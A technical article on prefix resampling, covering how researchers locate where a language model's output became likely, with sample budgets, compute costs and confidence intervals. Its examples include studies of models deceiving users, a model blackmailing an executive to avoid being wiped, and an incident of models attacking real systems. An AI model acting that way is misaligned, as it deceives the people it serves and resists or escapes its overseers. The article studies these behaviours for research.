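# Sample budgets, sampling error and granularity in prefix resampling studies

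## What prefix resampling estimates

Prefix resampling is a method for finding the point in a language model's text where its ending became likely. A researcher cuts off a text the model has written, has the model continue from the cut many times, and counts how many of the continuations have some property of interest, such as containing a lie or a wrong answer. Repeating this at different cuts shows where in the original text the probability of such an ending rose or fell.

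Prefix resampling depends on the randomness in how language models write. A model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. Each draw affects later ones, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used this to study deception. They repeatedly ran four models, with no instruction to deceive, from the same starting situations, such as a bluffing card game or the sale of a used car with hidden defects, and kept one honest and one deceptive run from each.

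A *trace* is the full text from one run, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers, the answer itself and, for an agent (a model that acts through tools), its actions and their results. A single trace is weak evidence of how likely its outcome was. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises with a misconfigured network. One model had stopped its attack after concluding that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the transcript, most of the new runs continued the attack, so the original run may have stopped by chance.

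### A ten-sentence lie

In an invented example, a shop uses a model to answer its customers. A parcel is late because the shop's warehouse forgot about it, but the model's reply blames the courier. The table shows the trace sentence by sentence and how many of 20 fresh runs from each cut contained a lie.

| Cut k | Last sentence before the cut | Lies in 20 runs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (the prompt alone) | 4 | 0.20 |
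| 1 | The customer asks why the parcel is late. | 4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Our warehouse packed it on Monday. | 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Nobody gave it to the courier until Friday. | 3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | This customer has complained twice before. | 5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | A refund would cost us 40 euros. | 6 | 0.30 |
| 6 | Customers rarely check with the courier. | 13 | 0.65 |
| 7 | The reply should open with an apology. | 12 | 0.60 |
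| 8 | I can say the courier held it up. | 19 | 0.95 |
| 9 | I will keep it short. | 19 | 0.95 |
| 10 | "We are sorry: the courier delayed your parcel." | (trace complete) | 1 |

The *base trace* is the trace that the researcher cuts up. A *prefix* is the part of the base trace from its start to a chosen cut, and a *continuation* is a fresh run of the model from a prefix to an outcome; many papers call it a rollout. The *outcome probability* p(k) is the chance that a continuation from prefix k ends in the outcome under study. Researchers can't observe p(k) directly, so they estimate it with p̂(k), the number of continuations from prefix k that ended in the outcome divided by m, the number of continuations per prefix. The values of p(k) plotted along the base trace form the *outcome curve*.

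A few more letters will be useful. L is the length of the trace in tokens, K the number of prefixes a study samples, and d the spacing between them. *Granularity* is the size of the unit between one sampled prefix and the next: a token, a sentence, an agent's step, or something longer. In the example the unit is a sentence, K is 10 and m is 20, which makes a *sample budget* of 200 continuations. (Cut 10 needs none, because the trace is already over.)

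*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity, the chance of reaching a correct answer, "success probability" and notes that other papers call it "potential" or "correctness score".

Researchers also need a rule for deciding what counts as the outcome, and it has to work on thousands of texts. Merrill and Srivastava built their situations so that the label follows mechanically. In the card game, a claim that does not match the cards is deceptive. For outcomes that are less clear-cut, researchers usually have a second language model label each ending, and p(k) is then the probability of that label rather than of the outcome itself.

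The endpoints of any such curve fix its net change. The example's curve starts at about 0.20 and must finish at 1 because the base trace ends in a lie, so its rises and falls must add up to about 0.80, whatever the ten sentences were. The researcher can learn how that total is spread over the trace. The change was abrupt if most of it falls in one place and gradual if many sentences contribute a little each.

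### Level, jump and point of no return

A study can aim at three different quantities here, and they need very different numbers of samples.

The *level* is p(k) at one prefix, such as the probability of the lie once the model has written sentence 5. Estimating it requires continuations from only that cut. Twenty continuations are enough to distinguish a level of 0.30 from one of 0.90, but far too few to distinguish it from one of 0.40.

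A *jump* is the difference in outcome probability between two successive sampled prefixes. Estimating it requires a set of continuations from each prefix, and the noise in both sets affects the estimate. The step from 6 lies to 13 at sentence 6 is large enough to show up with 20 continuations per prefix. The step from 4 to 5 at sentence 2 could easily be chance, and confirming a real difference of 0.05 would take roughly a thousand continuations per prefix.

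The *point of no return* is the earliest prefix after which the outcome probability stays within a stated margin of 0 or 1. In the table, with a margin of 0.10, it falls at cut 8. Confirming this requires samples along the whole rest of the trace, because the definition covers every later prefix. It also requires many samples at each prefix, because even if the true probability of a lie were only 0.80, 20 samples would include 19 or more lies about 7% of the time. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, treated an answer as settled once more than 98% of continuations agreed on it. It used 100 continuations per sentence, so at most one could differ.

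A model can recover after a sharp drop in the probability of a correct answer, so the biggest jump in a trace isn't necessarily the moment of decision. In one trace that Ko and colleagues studied, on a competition maths problem, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, the probability climbed to 0.80, and the trace ended with the right answer. Of the 358 traces in which they found at least one such sharp drop, 32.4% still ended correctly.

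A trace may also have no large jump. Merrill and Srivastava looked for sentences that raised the probability of deception by more than 0.3, and found them in 16.0% to 58.2% of deceptive traces, depending on the model. In the rest, the probability presumably rose in smaller steps, though the search sampled only about 15 prefixes per trace and could have missed some large jumps. A trace without a large jump still has a point of no return, because the probability eventually reaches 1.

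### Which probability p(k) is

p(k) depends on the model, the sampling settings and the remaining token budget as well as on the prefix.

The sampling settings matter because they change the probability of drawing each token. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution over tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so every continuation from a prefix is in principle the same, and p(k) can only be 0 or 1. Top-p discards the unlikely tail of the distribution. Bogdan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, while Merrill and Srivastava used temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 and a repetition penalty. A curve from one set-up would not necessarily look the same under the other.

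The effect of the remaining budget is easier to overlook. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut the traces of two small models on 89 maths problems and allowed each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning plus 512 for the answer. For one of the models, several curves rose cleanly mid-trace, a pattern that people read as a breakthrough. When Bulut raised the allowance to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes only 16 tokens long. The curves had risen where the remaining work began to fit within the original allowance. Of the 178 problem-model pairs, only one had a prefix that still showed an advantage when compared with fresh starts on larger budgets. A fixed step limit could produce the same misleading rise for an agent.

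The estimate is also conditional on the prompt. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed the opening sentences of each trace under the same question without the hint, varied how many sentences they included, and sampled 100 continuations from each cutoff. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer rose as they included more sentences, usually gradually, so the text carried the hint's influence even when the hint was no longer in the prompt.

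### From single tokens to whole sentences

Cutting a trace short is an older idea than resampling it. Bulut traces the practice to Lanham and colleagues, who in 2023 cut reasoning short and had the model answer immediately to see how much the stated reasoning mattered. Around the same time, researchers training models on mathematics scored each step of a solution by the share of continuations that reached the right answer, which is p̂(k) used as a training signal.

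In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled at every token of a base trace, which GPT-3.5 produced by always taking the most likely token. At each position, they listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, appended each in turn to the prefix, and drew 30 continuations from there, so a position with four such tokens got 120. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities to get the outcome distribution at that position, and sampled 300 complete answers from the prompt as a starting point. They did this for 30 questions in each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per base trace.

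They were looking for single tokens that change the outcome, and they found some striking ones. One question asked for the name of an American actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until the 34th token, where the base trace named Mia Sara instead and the distribution collapsed onto the wrong answer. Because the design samples each alternative separately, it also shows what would have followed if "Robin" had been sampled at that position.

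*Thought Anchors* switched to resampling by sentence, partly because a sentence often matches a step of reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues picked ten maths problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the accuracy curve could rise or fall. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations with it in place and 100 without it.

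They also compared resampling with the older method of forcing an immediate answer. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for 20, which is wrong, until sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal first. Resampling shows a steep rise in accuracy at that sentence, because p(k) measures how often the model reaches the right answer when it continues reasoning from that point. Forced answers don't show this rise, because the model had to answer before it had done the conversion.

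Macar and colleagues applied the sentence-level design to misconduct. In their scenario, the model is a company's email assistant and learns from the inbox that an executive plans to wipe the model that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 base traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations per sentence. Because all 80 base traces ended in blackmail, the curves show how blackmail came about in runs where it occurred. The overall frequency of blackmail is p(0), the rate from the prompt alone.

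### Keeping a sentence and resampling it

The researcher keeps sentence i by cutting the trace after it and letting the model continue from sentence i+1, and resamples it by cutting before it, so that the model writes a new sentence i and everything after. In the parcel example, keeping sentence 6 gives 13 lies in 20 and resampling it gives 6, which are the counts at cuts 6 and 5. Each set of continuations therefore provides both the runs with one sentence and the runs without the next, and a trace of ten sentences needs ten sets.

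Ko and colleagues made the same comparison at single tokens, using new continuations rather than those that had located the drops. On grade-school problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong, the model reached the right answer 60% of the time when it continued from just before the first sharp drop and 23% of the time when it continued from just after it.

There is a catch. Resampling a sentence does not remove its content, because the model may well write much the same thing again. Suppose it does so with probability q. Let a be the outcome probability after a sentence with that meaning, and b the average outcome probability after sentences that mean something else. Then

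p(i−1) = q·a + (1−q)·b

and, since p(i) = a, the jump is

p(i) − p(i−1) = (1−q)·(a−b).

With q = 0.9, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the jump is only 0.05, even though replacing the sentence with a different one would lower the probability by 0.5. So a small jump can mean either that the sentence made no difference or that it was almost certain to appear.

To separate these cases, Bogdan and colleagues also computed a version that uses only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original, as measured by a similarity score. This version estimates a−b but leaves fewer usable samples. With q = 0.9, only about ten of 100 continuations qualify, and they warn that estimates become erratic below roughly that number. Because an idea that is missing at sentence i can come back at sentence i+5, Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the content stayed away, and compared outcomes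 only in runs where it never returned. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the rate of blackmail, while sentences that laid out a plan had larger effects.

### Why the budget limits the conclusions

All of this takes a lot of compute, so researchers often draw fewer continuations than they would like, which affects which features of a curve anyone should believe. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 continuations for each candidate token at every position of a trace and got a curve that was smooth nearly everywhere, with a few sharp changes. With 20 continuations at every second token, the curve for the same trace was too jagged to tell real changes from noise by eye. A researcher who saw only the second curve might well have concluded that the model's answer depended on every other word.

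How a study divides its continuations matters as much as how many it has. *Thought Anchors* samples 100 continuations per sentence, or about 14,400 for an average trace. The same number would cover one continuation per sentence in a hundred traces of that length. Macar and colleagues did something close to this in a study of how a model screens résumés. They used 500 base traces for each version of a résumé and sampled one continuation from each sentence. A single continuation gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, so the data cannot show where the outcome of any one trace became settled. But grouping the sentences by meaning across hundreds of traces gave usable averages, which showed that remarks about the candidate being overqualified were among those that pushed the model hardest towards rejection.

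## How the cost grows with trace length

A study that draws m continuations from each of K prefixes needs K·m continuations. This count is only a rough guide to the computation required, because a continuation from the start of a trace can be hundreds of times as long as one from near its end. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways of using extra computation on a question, measures computation in generated tokens. Running time would depend on the hardware, batch size and degree of parallelism, which are not part of the method. Generated tokens are also a good unit for resampling, though they leave out some resource use that matters on long traces.

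### Counting generated tokens

Suppose that a continuation is as long as the text it replaces. From a cut at token t the model then writes L − t tokens, so m continuations take m(L − t). If the cuts are evenly spaced and the first comes right after the prompt, the remaining lengths run from L down to d and average slightly more than half of L. Adding them up gives

generated tokens = m × (sum of the remaining lengths) ≈ m·L·K/2.

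In the parcel example, the ten cuts left 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 sentences to write, or 55 in total. With 20 continuations per cut, the model had to write about 1,100 sentences for the analysis of a ten-sentence trace. (The approximation gives 1,000, and it improves as K grows.)

What happens on longer traces depends on how the researcher places the cuts. With a cut every d tokens, K = L/d and

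generated tokens ≈ m·L²/(2d).

A trace twice as long then has twice as many cuts, and each cut leaves twice as much to write on average, so the analysis generates four times as much text. If the researcher makes the same number of cuts in every trace, only the remaining lengths grow, and the total rises in proportion to L. The difference is large on long traces, as these figures for m = 100 show.

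| Trace length | Cuts | Continuations | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 250 (one per 20-token sentence) | 25,000 | 62.5 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 5,000 (one per 20-token sentence) | 500,000 | 25 billion |
| 100,000 tokens | 20 | 2,000 | 100 million |

The low-compute analysis of the long trace cuts it about every 250 sentences, so it could locate a jump only to within about 250 sentences.

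Ko and colleagues derive the same quadratic rule for d = 1, the spacing that requires the most generated tokens. With their 64 continuations at every token, a trace of 1,000 tokens requires about 32 million generated tokens. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the probabilities of all possible answers shift as a model reasons. The researchers cut every 16 tokens, sampled 16 continuations per cut and capped traces at 600 tokens, so the formula gives at most about 180,000 generated tokens per trace. That was few enough for them to repeat the procedure across sixteen models and four sets of questions.

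The quadratic rule has some practical consequences. Early cuts are the expensive ones: the first half of a trace accounts for three quarters of the generated tokens. Long traces also dominate the bill for a mixed collection. If nine traces have 5,000 tokens and a tenth has 50,000, the tenth takes about 92% of the total. And turning the formula round gives the longest trace that a budget of B generated tokens can cover at a fixed spacing:

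L = √(2dB/m).

With d = 20 and m = 100, a budget of one billion tokens is enough to resample a single trace of 20,000 tokens. Doubling the budget increases the trace length it can handle by only 41%, to about 28,000 tokens.

### When continuations are not as long as the remainder

All of this depends on the assumption about continuation length, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues describe as a simplification. Actual continuations can be longer or shorter than assumed.

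The choice of base trace can make the formula's estimate wrong. If a researcher picks a trace because it is unusually long, many continuations from its early cuts will finish sooner than the original did, and the formula will overestimate the cost. An unusually short base trace leads to an underestimate.

Sampling settings also affect how much text is generated. Merrill and Srivastava cut 100 short traces near their midpoints and sampled from the same prefixes under 18 combinations of temperature, top-p and repetition penalty. Continuations averaged 381 reasoning tokens under one of the most conservative settings and 558 under the most varied, 46% more for the same number of samples.

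Their full corpus fits the assumption badly. It has 91.5 billion generated tokens across 94.1 million continuations, an average of 972 tokens, or about 56 sentences, each. The base traces also averaged about 56 sentences of reasoning, but the continuations should have been roughly half that long, since the search for each trace's turning point began near the middle. Perhaps the continuations did run long. The totals may also count the prefix again with every continuation, in which case the model generated fewer than 91.5 billion tokens. A new study could measure its own continuation lengths with a short pilot of a few dozen continuations from an early, a middle and a late cut.

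Researchers can also cap each continuation at C tokens. The total then cannot exceed m·K·C tokens, and at a fixed spacing it grows only linearly once the trace is much longer than C. Ko and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for base traces on AIME problems, their hardest set, but only 4,096 for continuations. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues set limits of 400 tokens for an ordinary model and 1,536 for a reasoning model.

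Limiting the length of continuations can change p(k), as Bulut's false breakthroughs showed. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, cutting the 100,000-token trace at every sentence would generate at most 2 billion tokens instead of 25 billion. But if continuations needed as many tokens as the rest of the original trace, only those from the last 4% of the trace would reach an outcome.

### Reading the prefix

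A model must process the prefix before it can add to it. This takes less time per token than generating text, because the hardware can process existing tokens in parallel, while the model must generate new ones one at a time. The total processing time can still be substantial when traces are long.

If the software reprocesses the prefix for each sample, a continuation from token t requires the model to read t tokens and generate L − t. With evenly spaced cuts, both average about L/2, so the model reads roughly m·L·K/2 tokens in total and generates about as many. A prompt of P tokens adds m·K·P to the tokens read.

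Most of that reading is repetition, which *prefix caching* avoids. While processing a text, the model computes numbers for each token that it will need again when generating later tokens. The software can store these numbers and start all m continuations from them, so the model reads each prefix once instead of m times. Working through the cuts in order can reduce the reading further, because each prefix consists of the previous one plus d new tokens. In the best case, the model reads the whole trace only once.

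| Tokens of the trace read | 5,000-token trace, 250 cuts | 100,000-token trace, 5,000 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Once per continuation | 62.5 million | 25 billion |
| Once per prefix | 625,000 | 250 million |
| Once in all | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The numbers stored when a model reads a prefix take up memory, and software discards them when it needs the space. If researchers return to a prefix the next day because the first results looked interesting, the model will probably have to read it again.

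Caching also helps designs that draw very few samples per prefix. The résumé study by Macar and colleagues drew only one continuation per sentence, but all base traces of a given version had the same prompt, with a résumé of about 1,150 tokens, and neighbouring prefixes within each trace overlapped almost completely.

### Attention, labels and alternative tokens

Caching does not remove the cost of *attention*, the operation by which a model relates each new token to the tokens before it. In a standard model, the work for one token has a fixed part and a part that grows with the length of the preceding text. A continuation from token t to token L involves about (L² − t²)/2 pairs of tokens. Summed over evenly spaced cuts and m continuations, that comes to

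token pairs ≈ m·K·L²/3, or m·L³/(3d) at a fixed spacing.

The computation spent on attention grows with the cube of the trace length when the spacing between cuts is fixed, and with the square when the number of cuts is fixed. The average generated token has about 2L/3 tokens before it, which is about 3,300 for the 5,000-token trace and 67,000 for the 100,000-token one. This matters less for models that restrict attention to part of the text. Long contexts also take up memory, so a GPU can run fewer continuations at once. A token count therefore understates how much more GPU time a long trace takes than a short one on one's own hardware.

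Every continuation also needs a label. Merrill and Srivastava assign labels mechanically, which takes almost no compute. Macar and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, sort each response into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. If such a judge reads 1,000 tokens per continuation, including instructions, labelling the 25,000 continuations of the 5,000-token trace requires reading 25 million tokens, equal to 40% of the 62.5 million generated. For the 100,000-token trace with a cut at every sentence, the judge reads 500 million tokens, equal to 2% of the 25 billion generated. The share stays small only if the judge reads just the ending. If the lie could be anywhere in the continuation, the judge has to read as many tokens as the model generated.

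Identical outcomes need to be evaluated only once. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from points in their failed runs and ran software tests once on each distinct patch that resulted.

The last multiplier comes from drawing a full set of continuations for every likely next token, as Bigelow and colleagues did in *Forking Paths*. If a position has b such candidates on average, the formulas above need an extra factor of b. That study allowed up to ten, but most positions have only one likely candidate. Ko and colleagues found that for 64% to 78% of the tokens in their traces, depending on the model, the most likely token had a probability above 99%. If 70% of positions have one candidate and the rest have three, b is 1.6. The extra samples give the outcome probability after each alternative, which ordinary resampling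 provides only for alternatives that come up often.

### From tokens to money

Commercial providers generally charge most for generated tokens, less for input tokens and least for input already in their cache. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so this example uses invented round prices of $10 per million generated tokens, $2 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. It leaves out the cost of the prompt and the judge, and assumes that all repeated input is cached.

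| Trace and cuts (m = 100) | Generating | Reading, uncached | Reading, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens, every sentence | $625 | $125 | $12.50 |
| 100,000 tokens, every sentence | $250,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 100,000 tokens, 20 cuts | $1,000 | $200 | $20 |

The provider here charges a reduced rate for cached tokens on every request. At these prices, caching lowers the total cost by 15%, but it saves much more on late cuts. At a cut 90% of the way through a trace, the model reads nine tokens for every one it writes, so without a cache, reading costs 1.8 times as much as writing. Caching also saves more when the prompt is long compared with the reasoning. In agent traces, much of the length is tool output that the model didn't write, and rerunning the tools adds to the cost.

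Many research projects can afford $1,000 for a coarse look at one long trace, but almost none can spend $250,000 on a sentence-by-sentence curve of the same trace.

### What published studies have spent

Studies report compute in different units, so the table gives tokens or GPU-hours, whichever is available. Per-trace figures are the total divided by the number of traces. The entry for *Thought Anchors* is an estimate from the formula, using that study's average trace length.

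| Study | Sampling | Traces | Total | Per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Srivastava | 50 at each of about 15 sentences | 100,000 | 91.5 billion tokens; about 24,000 GPU-hours | 915,000 tokens; 0.24 GPU-hours |
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* | 200 per candidate, at every token or every sentence | 200 | 1.77 billion tokens | 8.9 million tokens |
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Paths* | 30 per candidate, at every token | 210 | about 210 million tokens | about 1 million tokens |
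| *Thought Anchors* | 100 at every sentence | 20 | about 600 million tokens (estimate) | about 30 million tokens (estimate) |
| Ko and colleagues | 64 at every token | 1,610 | 4,047 GPU-hours | 2.5 GPU-hours |

The largest corpus, Merrill and Srivastava's, also required the fewest generated tokens per trace, because they sampled at only about a quarter of the sentences and their traces were fairly short. *Forking Fast* drew 200 continuations per candidate but generated under 9 million tokens per trace, mainly because its texts were short. By the formula, drawing 200 continuations for a single candidate at every token of a 400-token trace would generate 16 million tokens. The estimate for *Thought Anchors* is probably low, since a few very long traces raise the average number of generated tokens more than they raise the average trace length.

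Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the amount of computation it requires, and they consider it better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. At the sampling rate of their blackmail study, analyzing a 50-sentence trace means generating about 2,500 times as much text as the trace contains.

Ko and colleagues reported their compute by problem set, which gives a rough check on how compute grows with trace length. Each trace took 0.56 GPU-hours on grade-school problems, 3.0 on the harder MATH500 set, and 7.5 on AIME competition problems. The quadratic rule would produce this thirteenfold rise if the AIME traces were 3.7 times as long as the grade-school ones. This is not a clean test, because the study capped continuations at a different length for each set and stopped sampling traces that looked hopeless.

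Merrill and Srivastava report a total of 94.1 million continuations, but the experiments they describe account for fewer than 74 million. They report 1.46 million sampled prefixes, which matches their 100,000 traces with an average of 14.6 prefixes each, and 50 continuations per prefix makes 73 million. Two side experiments, on sampling settings and on the number of continuations, add fewer than a million. The paper does not explain the remaining 20 million or so, which could be the runs from which they selected their base traces, or samples from traces that they later discarded. If the extra continuations belong to another stage of the work and were of typical length, analysing a trace takes about 22% less compute than the table suggests.

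The hardware figures are still useful for planning. The main run used about 24 GPUs for about six weeks, or roughly 24,000 GPU-hours, averaging 3.8 million tokens per GPU-hour. At that rate, each dollar in the hourly price of a GPU adds about 26 cents to the price of a million tokens. The models had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger ones would be slower.

At the same speed, the 5,000-token trace with a cut at every sentence would take about 17 GPU-hours. The 100,000-token trace would occupy all 24 GPUs for eleven and a half days, or for about an hour if the researcher cut it in only 20 places. Both figures for the long trace are too low, because the speed comes from much shorter texts and attention would slow generation on longer ones. All these times are proportional to the number of continuations per prefix, so using m = 10 instead of 100 would reduce the eleven and a half days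 to a little over one.

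## Sampling error at a single prefix

Ten continuations per prefix cost a tenth as much as 100, but the typical error of each estimate is about three times as large. This follows from treating the m continuations from a prefix as independent yes/no draws, each with the same probability p of ending in the outcome. (Here p is short for p(k) at the prefix in question.) A single draw, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1−p). The variances of independent draws add up, so for the estimate p̂, which is the average of m draws,

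variance = p(1−p)/m, and standard error = √(p(1−p)/m).

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability. With 100 continuations, it is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.05, and falls to 0.03 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. Because m is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many continuations. If the true probability is 0.5, getting within 0.10 of it in 95% of attempts takes about 96 continuations, getting within 0.05 takes 384, and getting within 0.01 takes about 9,600. At the invented prices used earlier, halving the error would raise the cost of the generated tokens for a sentence-by-sentence curve of a 5,000-token trace from $625 to $2,500.

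Separate runs of a fixed model from a fixed prefix are independent as long as the software uses fresh random numbers for each, and Bigelow and colleagues found that the noise in real continuations shrinks at the rate the formula predicts. The independence is lost when a researcher pools runs from several prompts to generalise beyond them, because runs that share a prompt resemble one another. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models' strategic reasoning in games, found that intervals that allow for this resemblance were typically about four times as wide as intervals that ignore it. A precise estimate of p(k) therefore describes only one prefix of one trace, and it can be a poor guide to what the model does on other traces.

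The formula changes for designs like *Forking Paths*, which draw a separate set of S continuations for each likely next token. The variance is then the sum of w²·p_w(1−p_w)/S over the candidate tokens, where w is a token's probability and p_w is the probability of the outcome after that token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and lead to the outcome 90% and 20% of the time. Drawing 30 continuations from each, 60 in total, estimates p as precisely as 122 continuations sampled directly from the prefix, because the choice of token no longer adds noise. But if the tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and are equally likely to lead to the outcome, the 60 continuations are only as precise as about 37 sampled directly, because half of them follow the rare token.

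### Intervals for a proportion

Researchers usually express sampling error as a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, normally 95%. The textbook version, the Wald interval, takes the estimate plus or minus z standard errors, with z = 1.96 for 95%, and puts p̂ in place of the unknown p:

p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1−p̂)/m).

That substitution makes the interval unreliable near 0 and 1. If all 20 continuations contain a lie, p̂(1−p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1, even though 20 runs can't establish certainty. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents that operate computers, advises against the Wald interval for this reason. The problem is common in prefix resampling because every outcome curve ends at 0 or 1. With a true probability of 0.02 and 50 continuations,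 36% of experiments produce no successes, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true value at least 36% of the time.

The Wald interval is also unreliable in the middle of the range. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its *coverage*, the share of experiments in which the interval contains the true value. At p = 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 draws but only 91.9% with 40. With 100 draws, it is 95.2% at p = 0.106 and 91.1% at p = 0.107. Coverage jumps because the number of successes is always a whole number, so a tiny change in p can move the true value outside the interval for a fairly common count.

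A better method goes back to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. It keeps the unknown p inside the standard error and collects every value of p that is compatible with the estimate:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z·√(p(1−p)/m).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2m) ± z·√(p̂(1−p̂)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m).

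The centre of this interval is the observed proportion after adding z²/2, or about two, imaginary successes and as many failures, which pulls it towards 0.5. The interval never extends below 0 or above 1, and it keeps some width even when every continuation ends the same way.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end is the value of p at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of successes is 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the probability of getting at most that number is 2.5%. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but the actual coverage is often well above that, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

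The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior for p, which puts a little extra weight near 0 and 1. After X successes in m samples, the distribution becomes Beta(X+½, m−X+½), and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. (If X is 0 or m, the interval extends to 0 or 1, respectively.) Someone who accepts the prior should believe with 95% probability that p lies inside the interval. Brown and colleagues found that the interval also has good frequentist coverage.

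In the parcel example, 6 of 20 continuations from cut 5 contained a lie, as did 19 of 20 from cut 8. The four methods give these intervals.

| Method | 6 lies in 20 | 19 lies in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.099 to 0.501 | 0.854 to 1.046 |
| Wilson | 0.145 to 0.519 | 0.764 to 0.991 |
| Jeffreys | 0.136 to 0.517 | 0.789 to 0.995 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.119 to 0.543 | 0.751 to 0.999 |

The Wald interval for cut 8 includes impossible probabilities above 1. All the other intervals extend below 0.80, well outside the example's margin of 0.10 for a point of no return.

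For up to 40 draws, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval. Above 40, they see little difference between these two and the Agresti–Coull interval, and prefer Agresti–Coull because it is simpler. It adds about two successes and two failures, then applies the Wald formula. The Wilson interval is on average no wider than the Wald interval, so switching to it does not reduce average precision.

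It is less reliable when p is very close to 0 or 1. For large m, its coverage falls to about 84% when p is 0.1765/m, or roughly 0.0035 with 50 continuations, because a single success then puts the lower end of the interval just above the true value. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* overstates the coverage when it describes it as close to 95% even with three runs and extreme success rates. The exact interval is safer for a study of very rare outcomes. All four methods also assume that the researcher chose m in advance, so a study that stops sampling once the results look clear needs different methods.

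The next table gives the error for some common sample sizes. The last three columns are upper limits on p when no continuation ends in the outcome.

| m | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Wilson interval if half succeed | Wilson limit | Exact one-sided limit | 3/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.215 to 0.785 | 0.324 | 0.312 | 0.375 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.280 to 0.720 | 0.194 | 0.171 | 0.188 |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.336 to 0.664 | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.094 |
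| 50 | 0.071 | 0.366 to 0.634 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.404 to 0.596 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues drew 16 continuations per prefix. If 8 of the 16 reach a given outcome, its true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. That uncertainty is acceptable when averaging over many traces, as they did, but too large for estimating the probability at a single sentence.

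### When no continuation shows the outcome

Suppose that none of m continuations contains a lie. The probability of this is (1−p)^m, which is 1 if p is zero but can also be quite high if p is merely small. To find the largest p that remains plausible, set (1−p)^m equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *REIN* (2026), a method for training models to reflect on their answers and abstain from unreliable ones, uses the exact form for questions that a model fails on every attempt. The upper limit on the success rate is 31% after eight failures in eight attempts and 4.6% after 64 in 64. These limits are slightly lower than Wilson's in the table, mainly because they put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each.

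The approximation 3/m is known as the *rule of three*, and doctors use it for complications that nobody has seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminded surgeons who reported operations without a single death that the risk of death could still be above zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. In smaller samples, the rule gives a somewhat higher, and so more cautious, limit than the exact formula.

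The rule also applies to an outcome that occurs every time, so it sets the minimum number of continuations needed to show that a trace has passed its point of no return. Even if all the continuations agree, it takes 59 to show that p is above 0.95, 149 for 0.98 and 299 for 0.99. *Thought Anchors* allowed one exception in 100 continuations for a settled answer. By Wilson's interval, the true exception rate could then be as high as 5.4%, so some of those answers may have been less certain than the study's 98% threshold suggests.

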